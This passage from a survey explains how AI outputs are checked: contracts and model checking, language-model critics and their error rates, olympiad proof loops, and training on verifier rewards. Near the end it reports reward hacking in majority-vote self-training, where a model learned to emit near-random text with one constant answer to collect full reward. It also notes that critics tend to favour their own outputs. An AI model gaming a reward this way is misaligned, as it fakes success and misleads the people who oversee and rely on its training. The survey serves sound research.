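Proofs about programs have the same weakness. A contract states what must be true before a program runs (the preconditions) and when it finishes (the postconditions). A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract for every permitted input.

The rules suggested earlier for property-based tests could serve as the contract for the list function in the opening example. The faulty version could not meet this contract, because Python sets have no guaranteed order.

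*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts to control what agents may do. A user describes a safety rule, such as which hospital staff may see which records. A model turns the rule into a short program and a contract, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again. The finished program then checks each action before the agent takes it.

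The proof covers only the step from the contract to the program. A model writes the contract and, if no user is available to clarify an ambiguous rule, picks the most plausible reading. Another model fills in the program's inputs while the agent is running. If it records a nurse as a doctor, the verified program will apply the wrong rule even though it satisfies the contract.

### Exhaustive checks up to a limit

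A full proof can be hard to find, especially for programs with complicated loops. A bounded model checker instead checks every run up to some limit, such as a maximum list length or number of loop repetitions. It turns these runs into one logical formula and uses a solver to search for a run that breaks the contract.

If the limit is one element per list, the faulty list function passes, because a single element is always in order. With a limit of two, the checker can find that the function returns [8, 1] when both lists are [1, 8]. Passing such a check is much stronger evidence than passing a few tests, because the check covers all values within the limit. But it does not rule out errors on longer inputs unless the checker also proves that no run can exceed the limit.

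### A compressor that need not compress

Lean-zip, a file-compression program written and verified in Lean, illustrates how a correct proof can leave important properties of a program unchecked. Its main theorem, presented in Lean (2026), is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A "compressor" that leaves its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. To exclude that, the specification would also have to constrain the size of the output.

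Lean-zip had a fault that its theorem did not cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that AFL, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, made it fail. A ZIP file states the size of its contents, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without checking whether the number was plausible. A 156-byte file with a stated size of about 18 billion billion bytes also triggered a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The runtime is separate from the kernel, so the error did not invalidate the theorem. The theorem describes the program as written in Lean, but how the program behaves on a computer also depends on the software underneath.

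## Language models as critics

Language models produce a lot of work that tests and proof assistants cannot check, such as proofs in ordinary language, research summaries and designs. The verifier for such work is usually another language model, or the generator itself with a different prompt. This critic is useful only if it recognises correct answers more reliably than the generator produces them.

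### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this by comparing a generator's average quality before and after a verifier filters or reweights its outputs:

**gap = quality after filtering − quality before filtering**

When answers are either right or wrong and the verifier either accepts or rejects them, quality before filtering is p and quality after filtering is the precision ceiling. In the running example, with p = 0.2, T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the gap is 69% − 20%, or 49 percentage points. The gap is positive only if T is greater than F. A critic that accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers has a gap of zero.

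A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. In the running example, the generator gains about 49 of a possible 80 points, a relative gap of about 62%.

One study sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had a model judge each answer once. For the smallest models, nearly every way of asking for a verdict failed to improve accuracy on mathematics problems. When models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the relative gap between accuracy with and without verification grew steadily with training compute. When different models served as generator and verifier, the gap grew with a stronger verifier and shrank with a stronger generator.

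The gap was almost zero on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% of the questions correctly, but filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds little.

A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular critic to check. The researchers expected a large gap on sudoku, where checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. But even on four-by-four puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained nothing, while the 72-billion-parameter version improved from 9% to 26%. The researchers suspect that most models' training data included many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku.

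### Recognising facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge a proposed answer before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to judge answers longer than the ability to produce them.

The researchers then retrained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models switched to producing the new answer but often still accepted the old one as well. A critic with this fault would pass an out-of-date answer.

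Commercial models show a similar gap on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When it judged proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones (T = 0.8) and 12% of the false ones (F = 0.12). Suppose two people propose different scores for a game and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2%, both 10% and neither 18%.

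This may be consistent with the result on Natural Questions, because the researchers supplied the false scores in the basketball test, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers. A model usually produces a wrong answer because it rates that answer as likely, so it will tend to accept the answer when checking it. F is therefore probably higher for a model's own mistakes, which are the ones that matter when a model checks its own work in a loop. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a model's own answers.

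More reasoning also left the overall accuracy of the verdicts about the same, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false.

### Which errors critics miss

In the experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found that critics accept fewer correct answers on hard problems and miss more of the errors that strong generators make. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 3 for the weaker generator and by only 1.2 for the stronger one.

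Individual cases suggest why critics miss errors from strong generators and reject correct solutions to hard problems. Weak generators often produce contradictions, which a critic can detect without solving the problem. A strong generator may overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound. Critics also tend to work out their own answer and compare it with the candidate's. On a hard problem, the critic's answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct solution.

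A critic's own problem-solving ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where balanced accuracy rose steadily with that ability. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a critic accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, so guessing would give 50%. It levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems and was below 50% on hard reasoning questions.

This limits what a developer can gain by paying for a stronger critic. When the generator was strong, filtering with GPT-4o helped only slightly more than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much. Critics have improved considerably since then, but so have the generators they check.

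### A loop for olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that requires full proofs. One model does all the work under different prompts:

1. Solve: write a proof, with instructions to be rigorous and not to hide gaps.
2. Improve: review the proof and continue working on it. This provides a second reasoning budget, which matters because Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its first 32,768 tokens.
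3. Write a bug report: check the proof step by step and list any problems.
4. Review the report: remove mistaken complaints. This step is optional.
5. Correct: revise the proof and go back to step 3.
6. Accept or reject: accept a proof that passes five checks in a row, or give up if serious problems persist.

The bug report separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument, so the critic skips any later steps that depend on it. A justification gap is a step whose argument is incomplete. The critic treats that step's conclusion as true and checks the remaining steps, so one report can cover several faults.

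With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1 for each check, a critic that required five clean passes would accept 59% of correct proofs and only one in 100,000 wrong proofs, provided its errors were independent. But an error that the model never notices will pass all five checks, and this is a particular risk here because the same model wrote the proof.

The loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. For comparison, the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose its best one for human grading. The chosen solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5.

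The improvement is large, but the comparison does not show how much the critic contributed. Huang and Yang restarted the loop an unspecified number of times, and each run could include many rounds of checking and correction, so the loop and the baseline used different amounts of computation. They did not measure the critic's error rates, but their impression from long use was that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes flagged trivial gaps.

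The scores may not be on the same scale either. The baselines appear to be percentages of the contest's 42 points, which include partial credit (16 of 42 is 38.1%), while the loop's result is a count of solved problems. The paper also reports five out of six as 85.7%, but the correct figure is 83.3%.

MathArena later tested the loop on a 2025 mathematics competition for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it. This is stronger evidence for the method because outsiders ran the test and the contest took place after the code was public.

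A similar loop with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did less well on the same olympiad problems. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, grading the final proofs by hand and weighting token use by price.

| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Loop with 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
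| Loop with progressively finer checks | 22 | 985,000 |

Both loops raised the total score, at seven to ten times the cost. But the better loop earned full marks on only one problem, and both lowered the score on problem 5 from six points to four. Differences in prompts, grading or the number of restarts could explain why this result is so far from five solved problems. With only six problems, chance could also explain part of the gap.

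### Acceptance on open problems

A contest problem has a known solution that a good student can find in a few hours. For an open problem, the probability p that a generated proof is correct may be close to zero, so most of the proofs that even a good critic accepts can be wrong.

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a research agent that writes, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary language. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, credits it with solving four open problems without human help in a study of 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study of 700 such conjectures in which a model screened the material before experts evaluated it. The study addressed 13 of them, five with apparently new solutions and eight by finding solutions already in the literature.

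The share of accepted solutions that experts judged correct shows how far to trust the critic. The ratio of 13 to 700 does not show this, and *From Solvers to Research* points out that it is not a success rate either, because it combines new proofs with literature searches and some of the "open" problems had already been solved.

That share could be very low. Suppose a system writes one proof for each of 700 problems and five are correct. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, the critic accepts four or five correct proofs and about 70 wrong ones. The critic can still save experts a lot of work by cutting 700 proofs to about 75, but its acceptance is far from a guarantee that a proof is correct.

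Aletheia did better on First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that mathematicians chose from their own current research. According to Liu, a majority of the assessors accepted its solutions to six of them. Because the lemmas were steps in the mathematicians' own work, p was probably much higher than for the Erdős problems.

Critics also miss errors in work that is largely right. OpenAI released eleven preprints on central mathematical problems after an internal review. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu helped develop, found a substantial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, twelve rounds of checks by recent Claude and GPT models found no error in an early draft of a proof in number theory. OSVerify found one that affected three places, even though it used an older model. Liu chose these cases to illustrate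 the system, so they do not show how often it raises false alarms or misses errors.

False accepts matter more when later work builds on them. Danus, a system from the same group, has several agents prove small results and share those that pass the critic. For one problem, it accumulated 3,157 accepted results, and the final proof needed 499 of them. If each accepted result had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 499 were right would be 61%. The system can delete a faulty result and everything that depends on it, but only after the fault is found.

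### Making critics stricter

Checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check finds a fault can catch more errors. Huang and colleagues call this pessimistic verification. In their tests, it improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting hardly improved. A subtle error may show up in only one check out of five, and a majority vote would overrule that check.

The best version also checks smaller and smaller pieces. It begins with the whole proof, then examines each half and each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. Rejecting an obvious mistake therefore takes little computation, and most of the computation goes to proofs that have passed the coarser checks. With three levels, a proof gets at most seven checks.

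On 1,000 graded olympiad-style solutions, this lowered GPT-5-mini's T from 0.92 to 0.85 but cut its F from about 0.34 to 0.18, so T/F rose from 2.7 to 4.6. At p = 0.2, that would raise the precision ceiling from 40% to 54%.

Some of the apparent loss in T comes from mistakes by the human graders. The researchers examined a sample of proofs that the graders had marked correct but the critic had rejected. With Gemini 3 Pro as the critic, eight of ten proofs contained a critical error that the graders had missed. With the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Rejecting a proof on any objection therefore works much better with a strong critic than with a weak one, whose false alarms soon exclude most correct proofs.

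#### Requiring support for every step

Pessimistic verification accepts a proof unless the critic finds a fault. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) instead treats every step as unverified until the critic writes a detailed justification for it, listing the assumptions and outside theorems it uses. The system accepts the proof only when the critic has justified every step. It can also reject a proof because the critic made no further progress, even if the critic never found an error.

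Sun compared a step-by-step method with an ordinary check of the whole proof on 21 research-level proofs, most of them from First Proof, that experts had labelled valid or invalid. The ordinary check caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a careful, convincing style. The step-by-step method caught all ten but failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs.

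In one of those three, specialists take for granted that a certain kind of group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The proof did not state this, and the model, which lacked that background, objected to the omission. A human referee from another field might raise the same objection. The sample is also small. A critic that misses a quarter of invalid proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

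#### Separating suspicion from judgment

Like the proposal-and-voting method for proofs described earlier, OSVerify uses one agent to propose errors and another to judge them. The proposer works through the proof part by part, and the validator classifies each suspected error as false, minor or substantial. The proposer can flag doubtful errors without causing many false rejections, because the validator removes its bad objections. Liu also cites evidence that models that cannot find an error can often correct it once they are given its location.

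The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method caught while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All four methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that the researchers chose to simulate problems too hard for a critic to judge reliably.

| Method | Putnam contest | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
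| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

A score of zero means the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting every proof. OSVerify clearly beat voting, even when both used the same number of tokens. But it still accepted 42% of invalid proofs on First Proof, so with T between 0.95 and 1, acceptance multiplied the odds of correctness by only about 2.3. Each set contains at most 50 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one or two false rejections, and a single changed verdict could noticeably shift the results.

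The validator can also check objections from other critics. When applied to a debate between several models on Hard2Verify, it raised the share of invalid proofs caught from 71.2% to 80.8%, with no false rejections allowed.

#### Finer scores and narrower questions

A critic that gives many candidates the same score is of little use when a loop has to choose among them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) address this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model gives 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, an ordinary judge reports 4, while their method reports 4.4.

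In one example, two agents had each written a faster version of a database query, but only one had properly checked that the results stayed the same. In 100 comparisons on a five-point scale, an ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. A method that used probabilities over a 20-point scale preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. If coin flips had settled the ties, the ordinary judge would have been right about 56 times, so the finer score contained extra information.

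The researchers tested three changes on pairs of successful and failed attempts at terminal tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic.

| Change | Right choice before | Right choice after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score level to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

The three criteria were whether the attempt met the requirements, whether its output had the right format and whether its logs showed errors. Splitting the question this way gave about as much accuracy as repeating it many times, with fewer calls. Song and colleagues also found that different questions complement each other. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two ways of asking for a verdict had gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points, but keeping only answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7 points.

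These improvements raise task success modestly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the critic to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised success from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect critic would have reached 92.1%, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues chose among three attempts, each from a different model, and reached 78.2%. The best of those models, Claude Opus 4.5, would have reached 76.8% alone.

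### Preferring its own work

A critic may also favour text because a model like itself wrote it. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model's most common score was 10. This could be a bias towards their own answers or a general tendency to give high scores.

The harm from this bias depends on how the loop uses the scores. Suppose a critic adds two points to anything its own model wrote. If every candidate comes from that model, best-of-N still picks the same winner. If the loop instead accepts any candidate that scores above a fixed threshold, more wrong candidates pass and the loop stops too early. If the candidates come from several models or from people, the critic can pick a worse candidate because its own model wrote it.

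Zhou and colleagues cite several studies in which language models acting as judges favoured their own outputs, but Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which models preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own. Those experiments compared models only with each other, and a critic may be worse at recognising quality in human work that differs from what it would have written.

Giving the critic a fresh context may help. Rethlas, the proof-writing agent that answered Anderson's question about rings, shows its critic only the proof and its references, without the reasoning that produced them. The critic cannot simply follow the generator's line of thought, although it may still tend to miss the same errors. For open-ended work, a developer can test for self-preference by having people rank a sample of human and model outputs without knowing who wrote them, then comparing their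 ranking with the critic's.

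## From selecting outputs to training on them

A loop that only filters outputs leaves the generator unchanged, so it spends compute on the same kinds of rejected candidates with every request. A developer can also use the verifier's verdicts to train the generator to produce acceptable candidates more often.

### Three uses of one verifier

Rejection sampling filters candidates at run time. In the running example (p = 0.2, T = 0.9, F = 0.1), 26% of candidates pass, so each request takes 3.8 draws on average.

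Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this work before deployment:

1. Draw several candidates for each of many training tasks.
2. Discard the candidates that the verifier rejects.
3. Train the model to reproduce the rest, by raising the probability it gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word).
4. If desired, repeat with the updated model.

Reinforcement learning turns the verdict into a numerical reward. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works like this:

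1. Draw a group of candidates, often 8 or 16, for one task from the current model.
2. Give each accepted candidate a reward of 1 and each rejected one a reward of 0.
3. Compute each candidate's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model so that candidates with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
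5. Move on to other tasks, always sampling from the updated model.

If the verifier accepts two of eight candidates, the advantages are 1.73 for the accepted ones and −0.58 for the others. The model therefore also learns from rejected candidates, which fine-tuning on accepted outputs discards. This difference may not matter much in practice, since Dorner and colleagues cite experiments in which such fine-tuning was competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward.

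| Use of the verifier | Computation before deployment | Candidates per request | Verifier needed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None | 3.8 on average | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on accepted outputs | One or a few rounds of sampling, checking and training | 1 | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sampling, checking and training at every step | 1 | No |

Training is worthwhile if the model will handle enough requests to recover the cost. It is also the only way to benefit from a verifier, such as an answer key, that exists only for the training tasks. A developer can also train a model and then filter its outputs.

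### The best a trained model can do

Suppose training maximises the reward R on one task, minus a penalty of weight λ for departing from the base model, meaning the model before training:

**average of [R(x) − λ log(π(x)/π₀(x))]**

Here π₀(x) and π(x) are the chances that the base model and the trained model produce output x, and the average runs over the trained model's outputs. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. To find the best π, define

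**π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/λ) / Z**

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(x) = λ log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + λ log Z. When this replaces R in the objective, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

**λ log Z − λ × (KL divergence of π from π\*)**

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best possible model.

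With an accept-or-reject reward, training multiplies the probability of each accepted output, relative to the rejected ones, by exp(1/λ). As λ approaches zero, the probability of the rejected outputs goes to zero and the accepted ones keep their original proportions. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limit is the distribution rejection sampling produces. The table shows the running example.

| λ | Outputs accepted | Outputs correct |
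|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 20% |
| 1 | 49% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 68% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 69% |

An ideal optimiser on one task therefore reaches the same 69% precision ceiling as the filter. Every output the verifier accepts earns the same reward, whether correct or wrong, so the objective doesn't favour the correct ones.

Setting the penalty λ to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. At zero, any model that produces only accepted outputs earns the maximum reward, including one that always repeats a single wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

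Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the base model. If no scores tie, a candidate that outscores a share u of the base model's outputs becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives a KL divergence of

**log N − (N − 1)/N**

Ties can only reduce the divergence, so this is an upper bound. With natural logarithms, the bound is 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. For rejection sampling in the running example, the divergence is log(1/0.26), or about 1.35. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, but training has no such limit, so a trained model can move much further from its base model.

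### Where the equivalence stops

The derivation treats each task separately and lets the optimiser choose the probability of every output, but a real model uses the same weights for all tasks. Sharing weights makes training useful because what the model learns on tasks with a verifier can carry over to tasks without one. However, an update that helps on one task can also hurt on another.

The formula also raises the probability of a correct output however rare it is, but in real training a model learns only from the outputs it has sampled. If p is 0.001, a group of eight contains no correct candidate 99.2% of the time. If the verifier rejects all eight, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the tasks a model could learn the most from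 therefore contribute nothing to the reward signal.

Repeated rounds of training can bring harder tasks within reach as the model succeeds on easier ones. In the ideal case, a second round on the same task does nothing because the verifier already accepts every output, but real training makes gradual progress. In *h1* (2025), training on chains of up to three steps raised success on four-step chains from 6.7% to 15.6%. If every four-step chain had the average success rate, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success would rise from 43% to 74%, which gives the next round much more to learn from.

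### Why training a verifier first can help

Suppose people compare pairs of summaries and mark the better one in each pair. A developer can fit the generator to these preferences directly, or fit a reward model to them and use it as a verifier to rank new summaries from the generator. The second method usually works better. It is not obvious why, since the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons and so adds no information.

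*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two routes lead to the same generator under idealised conditions, namely that optimisation is exact and that the reward models and generators can represent the same set of preferences.

They then compared the routes on a summarisation task with models from the Pythia family. Both routes used the same comparisons, starting model and training method, which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair relative to the other. For the second route, the generator wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this gap stayed about the same as the amount of data changed.

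Two explanations for the second route's advantage did not fit the results. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for that route barely helped, so the extra samples were probably not just making optimisation easier. The second route also did better than the first when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, so its advantage did not depend on varied data.

Swamy and colleagues propose that recognising a good summary takes a simpler rule than writing one, and that a network learns simple rules from fewer examples. If so, fitting the reward model first narrows the search to generators that are best according to some simple rule. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the generator chose among summaries about as well as one the generator's size.

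If they are right, the advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as generating. The researchers tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, the second route gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A verifier for this score needs the reference, and a generator that had the reference could copy it.

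These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the theory. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement of any kind, but the ROUGE-L case did leave some, since further direct fitting still raised the score slightly. However, the evidence comes from one kind of task and one family of small models. It is also less relevant to verifiers such as tests and answer keys, which the developer does not have to train.

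### The dispute over new abilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check, such as tests or answer matching, as the reward. It can greatly raise a model's accuracy on single attempts. Researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already give.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the coverage of base models and their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher coverage with one or a few samples per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. In one training run, single-attempt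 accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 samples fell.

Training can raise average accuracy while lowering coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct sample. Suppose there are two tasks, and training raises the chance that a sample is correct from 0.2 to 0.9 on the first and lowers it from 0.01 to zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from about 10% to 45%, but expected coverage with 256 samples per task falls from 96% to 50%.

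Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had sound reasoning in at least one answer for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also led on programming problems, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

The researchers also argued that the trained model's solutions already exist in the base model's distribution. In a test on only two problems, the base model assigned high probability to those solutions. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, raised coverage at every number of samples.

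The loss of coverage must come from the limits of real training, such as small groups and shared weights, because the objective alone would not cause it. With an oracle verifier and a vanishing penalty, the ideal model π\* always answers correctly on every task that the base model has any chance of solving. A KL penalty does not reliably prevent the loss. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but coverage with 128 samples was much lower.

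Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics contest. They also built a hybrid of the base and trained models. At each token, the hybrid uses the trained model's top choice if it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model.

| Samples per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
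|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The hybrid took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, yet recovered about 90% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. Choices later in the response mattered more and were harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting the word by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

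The hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 samples is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. This result suggests that a model can gain accuracy without losing so much variety. However, the hybrid is a research tool, since it must run both models at every token.

Some comparisons are less careful. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes its result as "decisive" based on a test that cost about three dollars. Coverage with 64 samples fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem on a set of 30.

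### What longer training and outside help add

A fall in average coverage can hide newly solved problems, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimate of p is 1/8, which already implies near-certain success within 256 samples. More training on that problem cannot raise its coverage much, but it can still reduce the variety of the model's answers. (The estimate is rough. A problem with p = 0.005 also produces a success in eight samples 4% of the time, and its coverage with 256 samples is only 72%.)

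Much of the damage came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average accuracy on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight samples, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. They gave wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, so training could still push the model away from its mistakes on these problems.

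Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems during ordinary training. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes. A model with a 0.002 probability of solving a problem on each sample has a 60% chance of failing all 256 times, so a second batch from the same model would often solve it.

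Longer training has helped on some tasks. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) examines ProRL, a model trained with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, it answered 96% correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. On leg-counting puzzles, it solved 28% in one attempt, compared with the base model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%. Across several models, reinforcement learning preserved most of the base models' successes and added some new ones, but it lost more than it added.

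*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that 2,000 more training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a separate test with 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29 grade-school problems whose answers training had corrected. The base model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single samples, so the test provides little evidence about hard ones.

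Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights what the base model can already sample. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that improving the parts of a task can produce solutions that the base model lacked. Both can be true of the same model. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the task 12% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but no practical amount of sampling would have found the full solution.

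Cai and colleagues obtained a clearer increase in coverage with help from a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what the model being trained could solve. The teacher then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions before continuing with GRPO. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, coverage with 256 samples rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

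Of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, 226 became solvable, while about 38 others became unsolvable. Chance alone would produce roughly equal movement in both directions, so most of this gain is probably real. But it does not refute Yue and colleagues, who already held that a teacher's solutions can add abilities. The effect of ordinary RLVR also varied a lot in these experiments. It cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4% and raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%.

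Ordinary RLVR on small open models seems mostly to concentrate probability on answers the model could already reach, though on some tasks it also makes new answers reachable. The experiments do not settle whether the same is true of the much larger training runs behind the leading commercial models.

How much lost coverage matters to a generator–verifier loop depends on the verifier. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, raising a task's p from 0.2 to 0.6 raises its precision ceiling from 69% to 93%, provided the error rates stay the same. Losing a task with p = 0.01 matters little, because its ceiling was only 8%. With a proof checker, the loop was certain to solve that same task eventually, so losing it matters far more.

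### Training on majority votes

RLVR needs a source of correct answers or tests. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) replaced that source with a vote among the model's own answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Solutions whose final answer matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. The researchers used these rewards to update the model, then repeated the process with new votes.

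This verifier makes no mistakes when the majority is right, but otherwise it rejects every correct answer and rewards a wrong one. If the votes on a task never changed, an ideal optimiser would train the model to always return the majority answer, which would make it as accurate as majority voting. Any further improvement has to come from training on one problem improving the model's answers to others.

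Early in training, the method worked about as well as reinforcement learning with real answers. It roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it matched the best test accuracy reached with real answers. On the third and hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with real answers kept improving the model. Accuracy also collapsed on the easier MATH set when training continued for more than two passes.

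During the collapse, the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Because all 32 solutions agreed, they all earned the full reward. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which the objective encourages because giving a constant answer earns as much reward as solving every problem.

Three remedies helped:

- Stopping early. A labelled sample of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test set.
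- Fixing the labels. The base model voted once before training, and its answers stayed the same throughout. A constant answer then no longer earned the full reward. Training was more stable and accuracy was comparable.
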